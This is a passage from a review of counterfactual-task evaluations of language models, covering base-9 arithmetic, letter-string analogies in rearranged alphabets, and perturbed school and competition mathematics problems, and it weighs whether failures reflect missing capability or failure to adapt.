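Passing the check is good evidence that a model has registered the base and knows its highest digit, but it doesn't show that the model can add in that base. To find the number after 78 in base 9, a model only has to know that 8 is the highest digit, whereas to add 7 and 5 it has to work out that twelve is one nine and three ones, then write 3 and carry 1. The prompt for the check also advised the model to count up through the preceding numbers, a method the addition prompt didn't include.

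In the drawing task, GPT-4 passed the check but still failed to follow the whole instruction. The check was part of the main task, because the model had to add a line at the top of its picture and then flip or rotate the line along with the object. In the examples that Wu and colleagues examined, GPT-4 transformed the line correctly but often left the object upright. It could evidently follow the instruction for a simple shape.

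The addition task lacks a control, a component test with questions such as "In base 9, what is 7 + 5?" Without one, GPT-4's failures on two-digit numbers could reflect either a missing capability or a failure to adapt, no matter how well it did on the comprehension check.

### Practice and difficulty

One objection to the study is that base 10 and base 9 are not equally difficult for anyone who has spent a lifetime adding in base 10. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. (The same objection is central to a later dispute over letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet.)

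Wu and colleagues accept part of this. They tried to choose bases of similar difficulty but say that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

Their main reply is based on the distinction between competence and performance. People who are short of time may do badly in base 9, but the researchers expect them to succeed if they can take as long as they need and check their work. However, a language model also needs room to work, and Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that their tests may not have given the models enough. The step-by-step prompt let GPT-4 write out its working, but writing it out isn't the same as going back to check and correct it.

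The researchers also tried to restore performance by putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. One example is 25 + 68 in base 11. The digits 5 and 8 add up to thirteen, which is 12 in base 11, so the model should write 2 and carry 1. The left column then adds up to 9, so the answer is 92.

These examples narrowed GPT-4's gap but left it substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the benefit was levelling off by the sixteenth example. In bases 11 and 16, a single example lowered the scores, perhaps because those bases use letters as digits. The partial recovery suggests that the original scores understated what GPT-4 could do with help. But even a full recovery would have been ambiguous, because an example that spells out the method can teach a model a skill or prompt it to use one it already has.

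Wu and colleagues thought a better prompt was unlikely to close the gap completely, but acknowledged that nobody could rule this out. They also pointed out that the measured gap may be too small. Text about base 9 exists online, and GPT-4 was probably trained on some of it.

### The 2026 retest

Newer models appear to have largely overcome the problem. Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. For each finding, they ran the same test on every model and fitted a trend to the size of the effect. They counted a finding as expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026.

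By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. The expired findings include difficulty with arithmetic in other bases.

Queen and Zou of Stanford University posted the study in November 2026 without peer review. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a newsletter post about the study, Turner (2026) argues that months of review would probably have made its results outdated.

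An "expired" effect can still be present. If the original gap between two bases had been 80 points, a remaining gap of 16 points would count as expired. Queen and Zou also note that an effect can stay strong in some models after the overall trend has crossed the threshold. Still, the retest is a good reason not to cite the 2023 result as a limit on current models.

It says much less about why GPT-4 failed. The version that Wu and colleagues tested dates from March 2023, more than a year before the oldest model in the retest. Several different changes could have led to the later success:

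- Newer models may have learned a general method of addition that GPT-4 lacked. In that case GPT-4 had a capability deficit.
- GPT-4 may have had the method but kept slipping back into base 10, and newer models may be better at keeping to an unusual instruction. That would make its failure an adaptation failure.
- Newer models may have had more practice in other bases. Some of it could even have come from the study itself, since Wu and colleagues published their test data.
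- Newer models may do more work before they answer. A model with enough room could convert both numbers to base 10, add them there and convert the result back, without ever learning to carry at nine.

Each of these would produce high scores in 2026, so we can't tell from the scores which one happened. Similarly, a child who can subtract at ten may have got a subtraction question wrong at six because they couldn't subtract yet or because they misread the question.

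*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how researchers report results about changing AI systems, points out that a newer model can overturn a present-tense claim about what language models can do, while the older result may remain the best evidence about the system tested. The claim that language models cannot add in base 9 is now out of date, but GPT-4 did add much less accurately in base 9 than in base 10 in 2023, and that result still needs an explanation.

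Researchers could make some progress without running GPT-4 again, because Wu and colleagues also released the models' responses. For 27 + 62 in base 9, an answer of 89 would mean that GPT-4 had added as if in base 10. An answer of 90 would suggest that it carried correctly from the ones column but added the next column in base 10. An answer of 80 would suggest that it forgot the carry, which can happen in any base.

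Many answers of 89 wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model with no method for base 9 might also fall back on base 10. The step-by-step responses should be more informative. If GPT-4 regularly got individual columns right in base 9 but switched to base 10 partway through, an adaptation failure would be more likely. If it wrote that it was working in base 9 but still got the single-digit sums wrong, a missing capability would be more likely. The most direct test would be to give the same version of GPT-4 those single-digit sums on their own, if that version is still available.

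## Letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet

The base-9 study couldn't show whether GPT-4 lacked the ability to do the arithmetic or failed to apply it. A similar question arose over letter puzzles, and this time researchers on both sides ran further tests. The models they tested date from 2022 to early 2024, so the scores are out of date, but evaluators still disagree about what makes such a test fair.

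### One puzzle in two alphabets

A letter-string analogy shows how one string of letters changes and asks for the same change in another. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in 1985 as a simple setting in which to study how people see analogies. For example:

a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m. The last letter of the first string, d, has become the next letter of the alphabet, and the letter after l is m.

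Now suppose that the alphabet is in a different order. Its first half is x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and its second half is a h v g m u o p d i c s e. The puzzle is:

b f z t → b f z n
p d i c → ?

In this alphabet, b, f, z and t are consecutive letters and n comes after t, so the last letter has again been replaced by the one after it. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

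In either alphabet, the solver has to recognise how e relates to d (or n to t), see that the same change applies to the end of the second string, and find the resulting letter. Most people know the ordinary alphabet by heart, so they can recognise the relation and find the new letter from memory. With the rearranged alphabet, they have to consult the printed list for both steps. The dispute is largely about whether consulting the list is part of analogical reasoning.

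The researchers used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example in the ordinary alphabet | Does the answer need a letter that isn't in the string? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | Yes |
| Move the last letter forward | a b c d → a b c e | Yes |
| Move the first letter back | b c d e → a c d e | Yes |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | No |
| Fix a wrong letter | a b c w e → a b c d e | Yes |
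| Sort the letters | a d c b e → a b c d e | No |

### The claim and the first challenges

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), compared GPT-3 with people on letter strings, number grids and other analogies. GPT-3 matched or beat the average person in most settings without any training on the tasks. The people tested on letter strings were 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers concluded that large language models had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of new analogy problems. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the study under the same title with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the result for the number grids.

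Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string puzzles appear on many websites, so GPT-3 might have learned from them. They introduced the rearranged alphabet shown above and also lengthened some steps, so that a letter moved two places instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in each of the four categories that need a new letter. It did about as well as before at removing repeated letters and sorting. The original study's first author had expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people too, but 121 students still solved them with high accuracy.

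Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven alphabets and 420 puzzles at each level. They added 420 puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and 40 in invented alphabets of symbols. They gave all 2,140 puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a sample of 14 to each of 134 people.

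Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed fairly level as the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell with rearranged letters and fell again with symbols. This is stronger evidence than the overall gap, because the models generally did worse than people even in the ordinary alphabet. The base-9 study couldn't rule out that the altered tasks were simply harder. Here, the human results show that the new alphabets are not much harder for people, though they could still be harder for a model.

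Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one. When at least one of the two letters was out of its usual place, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93%. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. When two letters of the alphabet were reordered, it named the previous letter correctly in only about half of 28 cases, so its low scores on the puzzles are harder to interpret.

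The scoring involved some judgement, because these puzzles have no single correct answer. Someone who reads a b c d → a b c e as "replace the last letter with e" will reasonably turn i j k l into i j k e. Lewis and Mitchell examined samples of the wrong answers and found that 39% of people's and 22% of GPT-4's followed an alternative rule such as this. Counting those answers as correct would raise the scores to roughly 85% for people and 57% for GPT-4, so ambiguity explains little of the gap. Lewis and Mitchell's four error categories don't separate out answers that follow the ordinary alphabet, such as p d i d, which would have been the clearest sign of an old habit.

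### The reply about counting

The original researchers replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, which language models do badly. On this view, the models failed at counting, and the tests revealed little about their ability to see analogies.

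To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They gave it the alphabet and the puzzle, without mentioning positions or telling it to use code. In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to apply the change q a h v → q a h m to k w b f. It wrote a program that found the positions of the letters in the first two strings, which were 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (counting from 0). It then said that the last letter had moved two places and wrote a second program to find the letter two places after f. It correctly answered k w b t.

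Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. With code, it did about as well as people, and the difference was well within chance. Going by the error counts in the first version of the reply, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps, or 58% overall. With so few puzzles, that figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so we can't be sure that GPT-4 and people were equally accurate. But the improvement over 21.7% is far too large to be due to chance.

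In the first version of the comparison, the researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so the extra reasoning could have produced the improvement. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added controls to the published version, and these showed that access to code evidently made most of the difference. When they told the code-running model not to use code, it solved 22.5% of the problems, about the same as plain GPT-4. When they let plain GPT-4 reason step by step, it improved somewhat but still did clearly worse than people and than GPT-4 with code.

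Webb and colleagues also checked for contamination, because Hodel and West had published their puzzles before the training data for this GPT-4 ended. When the model used code, it got almost the same results with a new alphabet. An older GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles came out, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

As a component test, they asked plain GPT-4 how many places apart two letters were in the rearranged alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time. This looks inconsistent with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly, but the tasks are different. To name the letter after t, a model has to find t in the list and copy what follows. To say how n relates to t, it has to find both letters and work out the distance. The puzzle requires both operations, and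 the earlier comprehension check covered only one of them. (The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets.)

### Lewis and Mitchell's answer

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, denied that the puzzles require anyone to count. To solve the b f z t puzzle, they argued, one doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. One only needs the ideas of "next" and "previous", and what they mean in the alphabet provided. The new alphabets were meant to test exactly that understanding. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the puzzles so that arithmetic on letters would play no part. (The arithmetic is easy to get wrong, too. In their own illustration of the conversion to numbers, Lewis and Mitchell count from 0 in the first string and from 1 in the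 second.)

They added that code helped less with fixing and sorting sequences, where numbers are less useful. This matches the error counts in the first version of the reply, where GPT-4 with code failed all 20 fixing puzzles and 14 of the 20 sorting puzzles, but only 5 of the 40 in which the first or last letter moved. Many of the failures were still reasonable answers. In one sorting puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in order but also swaps the second and fourth. Given h r q a j, a solver who sorts will answer j r q a h, and one who swaps the second and fourth letters will answer h a q r j. Webb and colleagues counted the second answer as wrong but valid under another rule, and they put 22 of the 34 fixing and sorting failures in this category.

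Lewis and Mitchell's best new evidence came from number grids, which don't require anyone to count through an alphabet. Each grid has three rows of three cells, such as 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 followed by a blank. In the original study, the blank was always at the end. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions in a comprehension check. Replacing the digits with symbols, a more neutral edit, barely affected GPT-4's or people's accuracy.

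Difficulty with counting letters can't explain the drop on the grids, though some other auxiliary demand might. When the blank comes last, the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to produce. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to fill it using cells that come after it. The drop could reflect a weakness in analogical reasoning or only difficulty with the format. A useful control would leave the blank in the middle but ask the model to write out the whole completed grid.

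The human advantage was also smaller on harder puzzles. When the second string differed from the first in some further way, such as running backwards, people's accuracy fell to 36%, compared with 33% for GPT-3 and 27% for GPT-4. Unlike on the easier puzzles, people also did much worse when symbols replaced the letters.

Lewis and Mitchell did not test step-by-step prompts or models trained to reason, and the title of their journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), limits the claim to the model family they tested. Another study supports their results. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), children and adults easily transferred letter analogies to unfamiliar domains, but the language models did not.

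*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) later described a series of three internal computations that support abstract reasoning. Webb is one of the researchers, and the finding fits his side's view that the ability is real. It doesn't establish why GPT-4 failed on rearranged alphabets, since a model may have a mechanism and not use it on a particular puzzle.

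### Auxiliary task demands

Developmental psychologists have long debated this kind of question about children. A child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models by measuring the same ability in two ways, one of which placed more extra demands on the model.

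In one pair of tests, the more demanding version asked the model to write an answer. The other only compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a few given answers. Hu and Frank did this with number grids from the original analogy study and with trick questions such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (The tempting answer is $3 and the right one is $1.50.)

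In the demanding version of the other pair, the model had to answer a question about language, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical. In the simpler version, Hu and Frank only checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They also tested word prediction this way.

In all four areas, models did worse on the versions with more demands. The gap was largest for models that were smaller or had less training, so a demanding test can make a small model look further behind than it is.

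A model with no relevant ability will choose correctly between two answers about half the time but will rarely write the right one by luck, so it can score higher at choosing than at writing without having any hidden skill. The grammar tests avoid this problem because both versions involve choosing between two sentences.

Hu and Frank distinguish a test with fewer extra demands from an easier test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but handling them is still part of arithmetic. Turning the sums into stories about shopping adds a demand for reading, even if the sums stay the same. They call the test with fewer extra demands "purer" because it measures the intended ability more directly.

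Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to comparisons between models and people. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows it lacks the ability being tested. In one study they cite, people beat language models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

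They think the letter puzzles may have been unfair in a similar way. People also have to keep track of how far a letter has moved, but they can glance back at the printed alphabet. The same demand is much more disruptive for a model that counts poorly and can't run code. If so, the identical puzzles were harder for the models than for people.

Unequal instructions are a less likely explanation. Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt modelled on the instructions for people, including a solved example, and all three models did better with a shorter prompt that had no example. A more serious concern is that people could think before they answered, while the models had to begin the answer immediately and the researchers cut off everything after it. Millière and Rathkopf treat such a limit as a separate cause of failure, because a model may solve a problem only when it can generate more intermediate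 steps.

Another cause they describe is interference between two methods inside a model. Researchers who trained small models on a form of addition found that a model could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. A model's memory of d following c could similarly compete with a rearranged list in which s follows c, which would be a fairly literal failure to adapt.

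### Whether counting is part of the skill

Whether counting is an auxiliary demand depends on what the puzzle is meant to measure. Webb and colleagues want to measure whether a model can find a relation in one string and apply it to another, and for that purpose finding a letter's position is only preparation. Lewis and Mitchell want to know whether a model understands "next" well enough to use it in an order it has never seen. Keeping track of places in the new order is then a large part of the skill, and a model that needs a program to do this has failed at part of what the puzzle is meant to test.

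The 10.8% score on distances between letters fits either view. Webb and colleagues take it as proof of trouble with counting, but a solver who can't tell that n comes one place after t has also failed to recognise the relation the analogy depends on.

Both sides could accept that plain GPT-4 had a capability deficit, since it could not reliably identify small distances between letters even when asked directly. They disagree about whether that deficit counts against its analogical reasoning. The result with code shows that GPT-4 could work out what kind of relation to look for, devise a way to find it and apply it to new letters, but not that it could have reasoned in the new alphabet without code.

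Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the programs turned unfamiliar letter puzzles into familiar number puzzles. They reply that people also solve new problems by converting them into ones they know, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. This seems a fair defence of GPT-4 with code as a problem solver, and Millière and Rathkopf would add that a method need not resemble a human one to be general. It is a weaker defence of GPT-4 without code, because GPT-4 couldn't reliably do the conversion on its own.

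### Supplying an earlier step

Instead of supplying a tool, an evaluator can supply the result of the step that is in doubt. Hu and colleagues at Google built their 2026 benchmark of image and video tasks around this idea. They divided each task into subtasks, recorded which subtasks depend on which, and measured performance on each one in three conditions:

- Natural capability is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with no help.
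- Intrinsic capability is the share it answers correctly when the prompt includes the right answers to all the earlier subtasks on which this one depends.
- Resilience capability is the share it answers correctly when the prompt includes wrong answers to those subtasks.

A large rise from the natural to the intrinsic score suggests that the model's errors began before the subtask, while a low intrinsic score suggests that the model has trouble with the subtask itself. On cognitive subtasks, Hu and colleagues found that the average rose from a natural score of 0.41 to an intrinsic score of 0.72. The four strongest models had nearly equal intrinsic scores on these subtasks, between 0.80 and 0.83, although their natural scores differed more.

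Testing each step separately can identify what a model does badly without showing which weakness causes it to fail the whole task. In one task with six subtasks, models did worst on the fifth when tested on each separately, but supplying the answer to the second alone raised accuracy on the final question from 0.27 to 0.65. Across the benchmark, supplying the single most useful answer gave 84% of the benefit of supplying all of them.

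In the letter puzzles, plain GPT-4's 21.7% corresponds to a natural score. For an intrinsic score, the evaluator would supply the letters' positions and leave the rest to the model. Code is a less specific kind of help, because the model can use it for other steps too. In the k w b f puzzle, GPT-4's second program also picked out the new letter and assembled the answer.

### When help does the work

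Success with help is good evidence of a skill when the help removes an obstacle but leaves the solver to use the skill. A calculator is reasonable help in a physics exam but not in an arithmetic exam. An evaluator therefore has to say what the test measures before choosing the help.

Even well-chosen help can have unintended effects. Most models in Hu and colleagues' study did better on cognitive subtasks even when given wrong earlier answers, and in long chains of planned actions, wrong answers to the previous step eventually helped about as much as right ones. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though, because the researchers sometimes drew correct answers on the image as boxes or paths but gave wrong answers only as text. A drawn path may spare the model some of the visual work that the subtask is meant to test.

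It also helps to give the same assistance to a solver that is known to lack the skill. If a much weaker model also solves the letter puzzles once it has the positions, the positions have probably made the puzzle too easy to measure analogical reasoning. If only the stronger model improves, it must be contributing something of its own. (Brief training raises the same problem more acutely, because it can teach the skill it was meant to reveal.)

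A better test than code for the letter puzzles might be a table that lists the letter after each letter of the rearranged alphabet. The table would show that n follows t and s follows c, but it wouldn't reveal that these entries matter, because it would list every other letter too. With one-place steps, the solver wouldn't need to count and would have no familiar number sequence to fall back on. The solver would still have to notice that the last letter had moved forward and make the same change to p d i c. Success with the table would support Webb and colleagues' claim that finding letters was the obstacle. If the model failed even though it could read the table correctly, Lewis and Mitchell's doubts about its analogical reasoning would be much harder to answer.

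## Mathematics problems with changed numbers, clauses and methods

Researchers often use school mathematics problems for altered tests because these problems normally have only one defensible answer. Many letter puzzles have more than one, which makes them harder to score. Some researchers have changed only the numbers in the mathematics problems, others have added a clause, and one team edited problems so that the original method no longer worked.

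### Turning problems into templates

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions. But the questions were public, so some of that success could have come from recall.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates. One of the originals describes a collection of 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls make up the rest. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template replaces each number with a variable that has a permitted range. A program picks new values that meet certain conditions, such as giving a whole-number answer, and applies the same formula. It can also change the names of people, foods and currencies. Generating 50 versions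 of each template produced 5,000 new questions, all of them neutral edits.

Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions of the questions. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The paper says that every model's performance dropped, but its own table shows o1-mini rising from 93% to 94.5%. The table may also contain copying errors. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores on the new questions, down to the decimal, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals.

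Other versions added steps. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version cuts the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The longest also takes 25% off bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. Across all the templates, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79% to 68% and then 42% as clauses were added, while o1-preview stayed above 92%. The longer problems are harder, so the falling scores are weak evidence about adaptation.

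The largest drops came from a version called NoOp, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the paper's main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across all NoOp questions, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18%. Most models' scores didn't recover when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause.

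Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. But a model that had repeated the usual solution to the kiwi problem would have answered 190. If a habit caused the error, it was probably a more general habit of using every number in a question, which works for most school problems.

### Small samples and larger numbers

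The drops on the ordinary templates were much smaller, and critics soon questioned whether they were real. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that each baseline came from only 100 questions. If a model has a probability p of solving each of N questions, the number it solves has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). For Phi-3.5-mini, with p at 0.88, that is about 3.2 questions, so its drop of 5.9 points is within the margin of error of roughly six points either way. The original paper had also emphasized how scores varied among the 50 sets of new questions, but chance alone would produce at least that much variation.

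In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a simple question should answer it correctly every time if only the names change, so a coin toss is the wrong model for a good reasoner. They showed that Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of questions it had originally solved. This is a fair criticism of the model's reliability but weaker evidence about its reasoning, because picking out questions that a model solved once can introduce the selection error described earlier, and a model can understand a problem and still make a calculation error.

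The new questions also tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template can't reproduce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models added numbers of various sizes, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82% with the template's ranges and 87% with ranges closer to the original. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

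Larger numbers probably don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. When Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change, even before any correction for running 20 tests. When the researchers also allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight. (A drop that isn't significant may still be real, particularly when the baseline has only 100 questions.)

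They then tried to find out why the eight models did worse, by changing the format of the worked examples in the prompt:

- The drop for phi-2 persisted when the researchers reworded the examples but disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation. That points to trouble with arithmetic.
- The drop for gemma-2b disappeared when the model first listed the known quantities under a heading, so it may have had difficulty keeping track of them.
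- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral did worse only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain it. The researchers suspect that these two relied on patterns from their training data.

Długosz and colleagues present these as hypotheses, since a change of format can affect a model in several ways at once. Still, the hypotheses make it hard to defend a single explanation for all the drops. All the models in the rerun were fairly small, with under 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

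### Whether the extra clause is irrelevant

Chance can't explain the NoOp results, because GPT-4o alone lost about 32 points. The main objection is that some of the added clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In the kiwi problem, 190 seems clearly right because a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but another item is less clear. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini compared only the items left after the donation, $63 of bread and $24 of muffins, and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention the donation.

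*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this objection in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. On all 945, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

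The post presents this as a sign that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o also had no detectable drop on the filtered questions in the post's tests, so the choice of clauses seems to matter more than any progress since 2024.

The filter may have been too strict, though. It excluded a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kg each last season, although most people would presumably use the current weight. Because a model judged the clauses, the filter may also have removed those that tend to mislead models. It is somewhat reassuring that when Opus was the judge instead, it kept about a third of the clauses and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Giving the questions to people would be a better check. If nearly everyone answers 190 to the kiwi problem, a model that answers 185 has made a mistake, even if it is an understandable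 one.

For the 2026 models in this test, then, a large drop remains only when the set includes clauses whose relevance is open to argument.

### Edits that invalidate the method

None of these tests requires a model to find a new method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral edits of problems with edits of the same problems that changed the method needed to solve them. The problems came from MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The best models already solved more than 90% of the collection, so the researchers used only level 5 problems.

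Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds made two edits to every problem, a neutral one, which the paper calls simple, and a method-changing one, which it calls hard. They changed as little of the text as possible, but each edit had to change the answer so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the old one. A second student checked each new answer, and the team re-examined every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the key. This left 279 problems, each with both edits. The researchers didn't choose problems based on whether a model had already solved them, so the scores don't have that selection error.

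In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, of which 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second. This happens in two of their six possible orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

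Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it worked out that the three people had to sit together, but then followed the solution to the original problem and answered 1/12. Since it could solve the hard version half the time, those three errors look like failures to adapt.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without access to tools, because a program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. All 18 did worse on the hard edits than on the simple ones. Six of them scored as follows:

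| Model | Original | Simple edit (same method) | Hard edit (new method) | Drop from simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 points |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 points |
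| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 21.5 points |

Most models did about as well on the simple edits as on the originals, so new numbers or wording can't explain the much larger drop on the hard edits. MetaMath-13B was an exception. It solved 32% of the originals that came from MATH's training questions but only 7% after a simple edit. On problems from MATH's test questions, it scored 5% before the edit and 8% after, so it had probably memorised many of the problems it seemed able to solve.

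In the hard edits, the students not only changed the method but often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues say that the new problems need more difficult skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also notes that these edits make the problems more complex. Unlike in Luchins's experiment, difficulty alone could therefore explain many of the failures. A useful control would be a set of equally hard problems that don't resemble any well-known one. If models scored 78% on those too, their use of old methods would not explain the drop.

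### Errors from the old method

The wrong solutions offer more direct evidence. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model had solved the original or simple version but failed the hard one. After reading 20 errors, they estimated that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from what they call memorisation, such as assuming the original conditions still held or applying the original technique without checking that it fitted. With so few errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

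The estimates imply that o1-mini made this mistake on about 22 problems and Claude on about 29. The percentage is higher for o1-mini because it had fewer failures of this kind in total, 56 compared with Claude's 115. A stronger model makes fewer algebra errors, so errors caused by old habits form a larger share of those that remain. For o1-mini, 22 problems would be about 8% of the whole set, roughly half its drop of 16.5 points.

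Some of these errors had little to do with mathematical difficulty. One original problem asks for all whole numbers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean "round down". The only answer is 5. The hard version asks for the smallest n for which ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2, which is 10. o1-mini solved it in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it listed all the values instead of giving the smallest. In the response that the paper prints, it correctly found 10 and 13, so it had solved the new equation but gave every solution, as the original problem asks.

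The models rarely gave the original problem's answer to an edited problem. On the hard edits, such answers made up 15% of o1-mini's wrong answers and under 10% of most models'.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple edits from 58% to 83%, as one would expect when the original method still works. On the hard edits, o1-mini's score didn't change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers conclude that the old solution taught the model something useful but also misled it. Some of those 48 changes must be ordinary variation between runs, and a second run without the example would have shown how many.

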